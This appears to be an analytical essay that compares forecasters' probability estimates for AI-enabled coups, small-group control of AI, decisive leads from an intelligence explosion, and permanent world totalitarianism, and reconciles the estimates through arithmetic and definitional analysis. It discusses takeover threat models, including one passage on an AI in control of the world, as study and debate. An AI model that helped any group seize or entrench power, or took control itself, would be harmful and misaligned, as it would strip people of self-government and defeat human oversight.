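Clare's arguments fit the 3% better, but imperfectly. He gives an attempt at entrenchment a 5% chance of success once the technology exists. If 60% of American coup leaders had the technology and tried, each with that 5% chance, the result would be 3%. But an attempt by someone who already controlled the United States should be more likely to succeed than the average attempt, so the 5% would have to rise. A reader who shares Clare's general outlook could keep the 0.3% by assuming a coup is less likely. If one coup in five led to worldwide entrenchment, the chance of a coup could be no higher than 1.5%, which is below the 2% that Davidson gave when he ignored AI.

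Much of the tension may come from disagreement about the technology rather than the politics. Clare gives only a 25% chance that entrenchment becomes technically possible in the next century. If an AI-enabled coup requires similar technology, anyone who accepts both his 25% and Davidson's 10% must think the technology has at least a 40% chance of leading to an American coup, and a higher one if it might take more than 30 years to arrive. Davidson never gave a figure that high for the United States, so he is probably much more confident than Clare that the technology will come. If Clare's 25% is raised to 100% and his other inputs stay the same, the chance of *W* rises to 1.25% and the limit on P(W | K) rises from 3% to 12.5%.

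The limit applies only if both figures concern the same world and the period for *W* is long enough to include what follows a coup. It fails in several cases:

- **The period for *W* is too short.** Suppose a forecaster gives *W* a 0.3% chance within ten years, and expects only one of the ten percentage points for a coup to fall in that time. At most 30% of those early coups could lead to *W* within the ten years, and there is no limit at all for later ones.
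- **The 10% is conditional.** If it assumes that alignment is solved, and alignment has an even chance of being solved, those coups have a probability of only 5% and the limit rises to 6%.
- **The 0.3% is conditional.** If it assumes that there will be no intelligence explosion, it says nothing about coups that happen during one. A forecaster who expected every coup to happen during an explosion could think that half of them would lead to permanent world rule.
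- **Some permanent rulers do not count.** Clare's profile is about totalitarian regimes. If half of all permanent world rulers would be too mild to count, up to 6% of coups could lead to permanent world rule.

A permanent dictatorship in the United States that doesn't dominate anyone else is also outside *W*. One person could therefore consistently give a coup a 3% chance of leading to permanent rule of the world and a 50% chance of leading to permanent rule of the United States.

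### Alexander and Hadshar

Alexander says he worries about concentration of power, but less than he otherwise might. Hadshar calls its probability "high enough to be very concerning". Alexander's 30% estimate covers much more than rule by a few people, so it cannot be compared with her phrase. His doubts about company coups are compatible with her main concern, because she could accept that chief executives will never organise one and still expect a few of them to gain control through wealth and biased advice.

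Alexander and Hadshar make similar predictions about wealth. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a future in which many AI companies, their investors and their suppliers share control of AI. He thinks they might prefer to keep the existing political and economic systems and profit from trade rather than fight one another for sole control. Anybody with capital would become rich, including people who own land or have retirement savings in shares, and their taxes and generosity could support everyone else. Hadshar also expects owners of capital to become very wealthy, but she fears that the people at the very top would buy these owners' silence this way.

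Even if they avoided the phrase "concentration of power", Alexander and Hadshar could still disagree about whether rich people outside the leading companies and governments would use their influence to keep courts and elections working. Alexander's scenario needs them to do so, or at least not to help dismantle anything. Hadshar thinks many would accept the money, even if it meant their children would have no political rights.

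Another possible disagreement is about what people will notice. Alexander thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent a government plot. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that it will probably be hard to find out who has the best models and the most computing power, and what deals the largest companies and governments have made. Both could be right if people can easily see plots but not gradual changes.

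Their views on poverty need not conflict. Alexander gives only a 20% chance that AI will create an underclass that lasts for more than a generation. Hadshar worries that people in poor countries could starve, but she also describes a future in which voters live comfortably on state handouts while oligarchs make the decisions. Someone who thought that future much more likely than mass starvation could accept Alexander's 20% and still worry about who would rule.

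### Whether one group gains a decisive lead

Several disagreements about what will happen remain after the three comparisons. The first is whether one company or country can get far enough ahead to defeat or coerce everyone else. Clare's estimate depends heavily on this. Hadshar's concern depends on it less, because the executives of several evenly matched companies, or the central committee of an international project, could make the important decisions together.

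Some officials have expected such a lead. As US defence secretary, Mark Esper reportedly said that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive battlefield advantage for "many, many years". Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours lists reasons why rivals might keep up. An intelligence explosion could fizzle out quickly. Progress could also come less from expensive training and more from giving models extra computing power when people use them, which might let more companies compete. Filan suggested to Davidson that employees who move between AI companies keep any one of them from having very deep secrets. Davidson agreed that this probably evens out the competition somewhat.

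Alexander considers the speed of self-improvement one of the largest gaps in his understanding. Nobody knows how much progress a huge number of AI researchers would make without a matching increase in computing power. He thinks the process could stall completely or accelerate with no obvious limit. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes a stall less likely. But a faster pace does not necessarily produce a decisive lead. Suppose a company's pace doubles when it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival's pace doubles when it reaches the same point three months later. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old pace, while the rival makes three months' worth. The lead therefore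 grows from three months of old-pace progress to six and then stops growing, and the rival is still only three months behind by the calendar.

In this simple model, the advantage equals the lead in months multiplied by how many times faster progress becomes. With METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead would become an advantage of 3.3 to 8.7 months of progress at the old pace. That might win a company many customers but probably would not let it coerce the rest of the world. If the pace increased twentyfold, the same lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a government facing weapons five years ahead of its own would have much more to fear.

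The lead could also grow if the rival never achieved the same acceleration, perhaps because the leader had bought most of the available computing power. It could shrink if the rival stole the leader's methods, as Lifland and his colleagues think China probably could. The finding that research has sped up is therefore clearer evidence that an explosion will happen than that one company or country will win it. Even a large software advantage would take time to become a military one, because somebody would have to build the weapons.

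### Whether anyone tries, and whether others can stop them

Clare gives a 25% chance that a leader or group will try to entrench their rule once the technology allows it. Davidson suggested a 40% chance that an executive at a leading AI company would decide to do something egregious. His estimate is higher even though it covers far fewer people. Part of the difference comes from what counts as trying, since Clare requires an attempt at permanent rule and Davidson requires only an attempt to seize power. It would still be strange to believe that an AI executive is more likely to attempt a coup than at least one of the world's rulers is to attempt to stay in power forever.

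Many rulers have wanted to stay in power. Several Chinese emperors tried potions for immortality, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for research into longer life and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of public money on similar research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. These cases show that the wish is common, but they are weaker evidence of how many rulers would risk fighting the rest of the world to fulfill it, because none of these efforts required that risk.

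Whether resistance to a coup works depends partly on whether opponents know about one another. Davidson described a tactic from Singh's book on coups in which the plotters call a meeting of senior commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could use this tactic to defeat a majority that would have preferred the old government.

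Hadshar gives another reason for doubt. Powerful people are divided about whether to push for safer AI development, even though an AI catastrophe would be bad for nearly everybody. But she also thinks AI could make resistance easier. If ordinary people had tools that helped them coordinate quickly, a majority might become more powerful than ever. The same tools would help plotters coordinate, though plotters are fewer and already have ways to talk to one another.

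A forecaster who thinks the public will have good tools and reliable information should lower her estimates of both coups and small-group control. If she thinks only that armies will be hard to capture, she should lower her estimate of coups but may have little reason to change her estimate of control through wealth.

### Whether power lasts once someone has it

Davidson finds it easy to imagine coup leaders keeping power for a very long time, while Hadshar is sceptical that anything lasts forever. They may not disagree, since "a very long time" could mean 80 years or a million. If each gave the probability that a regime would still be in power after 100 years and after 10,000 years, they might disagree only about the second.

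Hadshar extends her scepticism to AI takeover. She points out that an AI in control of the world could later meet aliens, or change its own goals and treat humans differently. However, if AI could enforce treaties permanently, several dictatorships could divide up the universe and never have to compete. She is unsure whether such enforcement will be technically possible.

This disagreement affects some of the published figures far more than others. Someone certain that no government could last a thousand years would reduce Caplan's 5% and Clare's and Althaus's figures to zero, but would have no reason to change Davidson's 10%.

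### Disagreements about value

Two forecasters with a complete record of the next thousand years could settle any disagreement about who gained power, how they did it and how long they kept it, but they could still disagree about whether a comfortable society ruled by a few people was a catastrophe.

Chalmers's test, which bars the disputed word to see whether the disagreement survives, can mislead when the word is a moral one. Two people who can't say "catastrophe" can say "bad", and if that is barred too they might try "worth preventing", but eventually they will run out of words for what they disagree about. Chalmers says this can happen with moral terms and does not make moral disagreements verbal. People whose language had only one moral word could not restate a moral argument without it, but they would still have something to argue about.

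Hadshar identifies one such disagreement. Some people think political power is valuable in itself, so taking it away from nearly everyone is a loss even if they stay healthy and rich. Others value it only because it helps prevent tyranny, so they would see no remaining problem if a kind dictator could guarantee everyone's welfare forever.

Alexander's forecasts show how much an estimate can depend on what counts as success. He gives a 40% chance that the world in 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to people today. The other 20 percentage points include futures in which entertainment and comfort make people very happy while they lose important parts of human life. Someone who cares only about happiness might count all 40 points as success, while someone who cares about self-government might count far fewer.

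Facts and values are often mixed together. Hadshar says that if people had to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some would definitely prefer the government and others Google. She imagines that those who prefer Google expect it to be more competent, while those who prefer the government care more about representation and think the checks on governments are stronger. Evidence about how well each would govern could change some minds, but it would do little to persuade someone who would accept being governed less well in return for being represented.

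### Differences that are only imprecision

Some gaps between estimates come from inconsistency in how people answer, rather than from different definitions or beliefs. A gap between two people's estimates is hard to interpret if one person's estimates would vary at least as much when they answered again or answered a slightly different question.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Hadshar cites shows how large these differences can be. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. They put the chance of full automation before 2050 at only about 20%. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

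The two wordings probably led respondents to think about the problem differently. Tasks may bring to mind what computers can already do, while occupations may bring to mind a particular doctor or plumber who seems hard to replace. Some delay would also make sense if respondents thought the second question was about when employers would actually replace people, but 69 years is a long delay. Alexander gives an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them.

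A wording effect of this size could change an estimate of power concentration. Davidson's 30-year period ends in 2055. A forecaster who started from the 2047 date would expect most of the necessary technology to exist by 2055, while one who started from 2116 would not. They might give very different probabilities of a coup even if they would answer both survey questions the same way.

Social considerations can also affect an estimate. Alexander admits he may be attached to his 20% for AI eliminating humanity partly because it does not sound too high or too low. If another forecaster said 15% or 25%, it would be a mistake to look for a deep difference between their theories.

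Imprecise estimates can also substantially change the 3% limit on the share of American coups that lead to worldwide entrenchment. With Clare's first estimate of 1 in 30,000, the same calculation gives a limit of about one in 3,000. With the higher inputs suggested earlier, which raise his result to about 1.7%, the limit is one in six. So 3% is not a precise boundary, though even one in six would be hard to accept for somebody who thinks that most American coup leaders would end up ruling the world.

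### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Critics could reasonably conclude that nobody should use these figures, because Clare's estimate changed so much within months and Davidson has little confidence in his own. Publishing a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, and people who see it may adjust their own guesses towards it.

Very small probabilities have a further problem, because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose a reader thinks Clare's calculation has a 90% chance of being roughly right, in which case the risk is 0.3%. There is a 10% chance that it overlooks something important, in which case she would put the risk at 5%:

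0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.77%

Her estimate is more than twice Clare's, and about two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is mistaken. She could reduce her uncertainty about each of his three inputs, and most of the risk would remain. The same adjustment would matter much less for Davidson's 10%, since a small chance of a serious mistake adds little to an already large number.

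These are good reasons not to choose between two policies because one appears to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points more. They are weaker reasons to give up numbers altogether, because numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Calling a coup "a real possibility" and permanent world dictatorship "very unlikely" is too vague to check. But someone who puts the probabilities at 10% and 0.3%, and assumes that such a dictatorship would begin with a coup, must believe that a coup would have a 3% chance of leading to one, and can consider whether that seems right.

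Rough numbers can also show which assumptions matter most to a forecaster. Caplan puts the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5%. His estimate falls to 3% if cheap genetic screening for personality becomes available and parents can use it freely, and rises to 10% if governments regulate it extensively. It is 0.1% if the number of independent countries stays the same and 25% if that number falls to one. Regulation of screening therefore changes his estimate by a factor of about three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250. Even if all four figures were wrong by a factor of five, they would still show that he worries much more about world government than about genetic screening, so someone who wanted to change his mind would start with world government.
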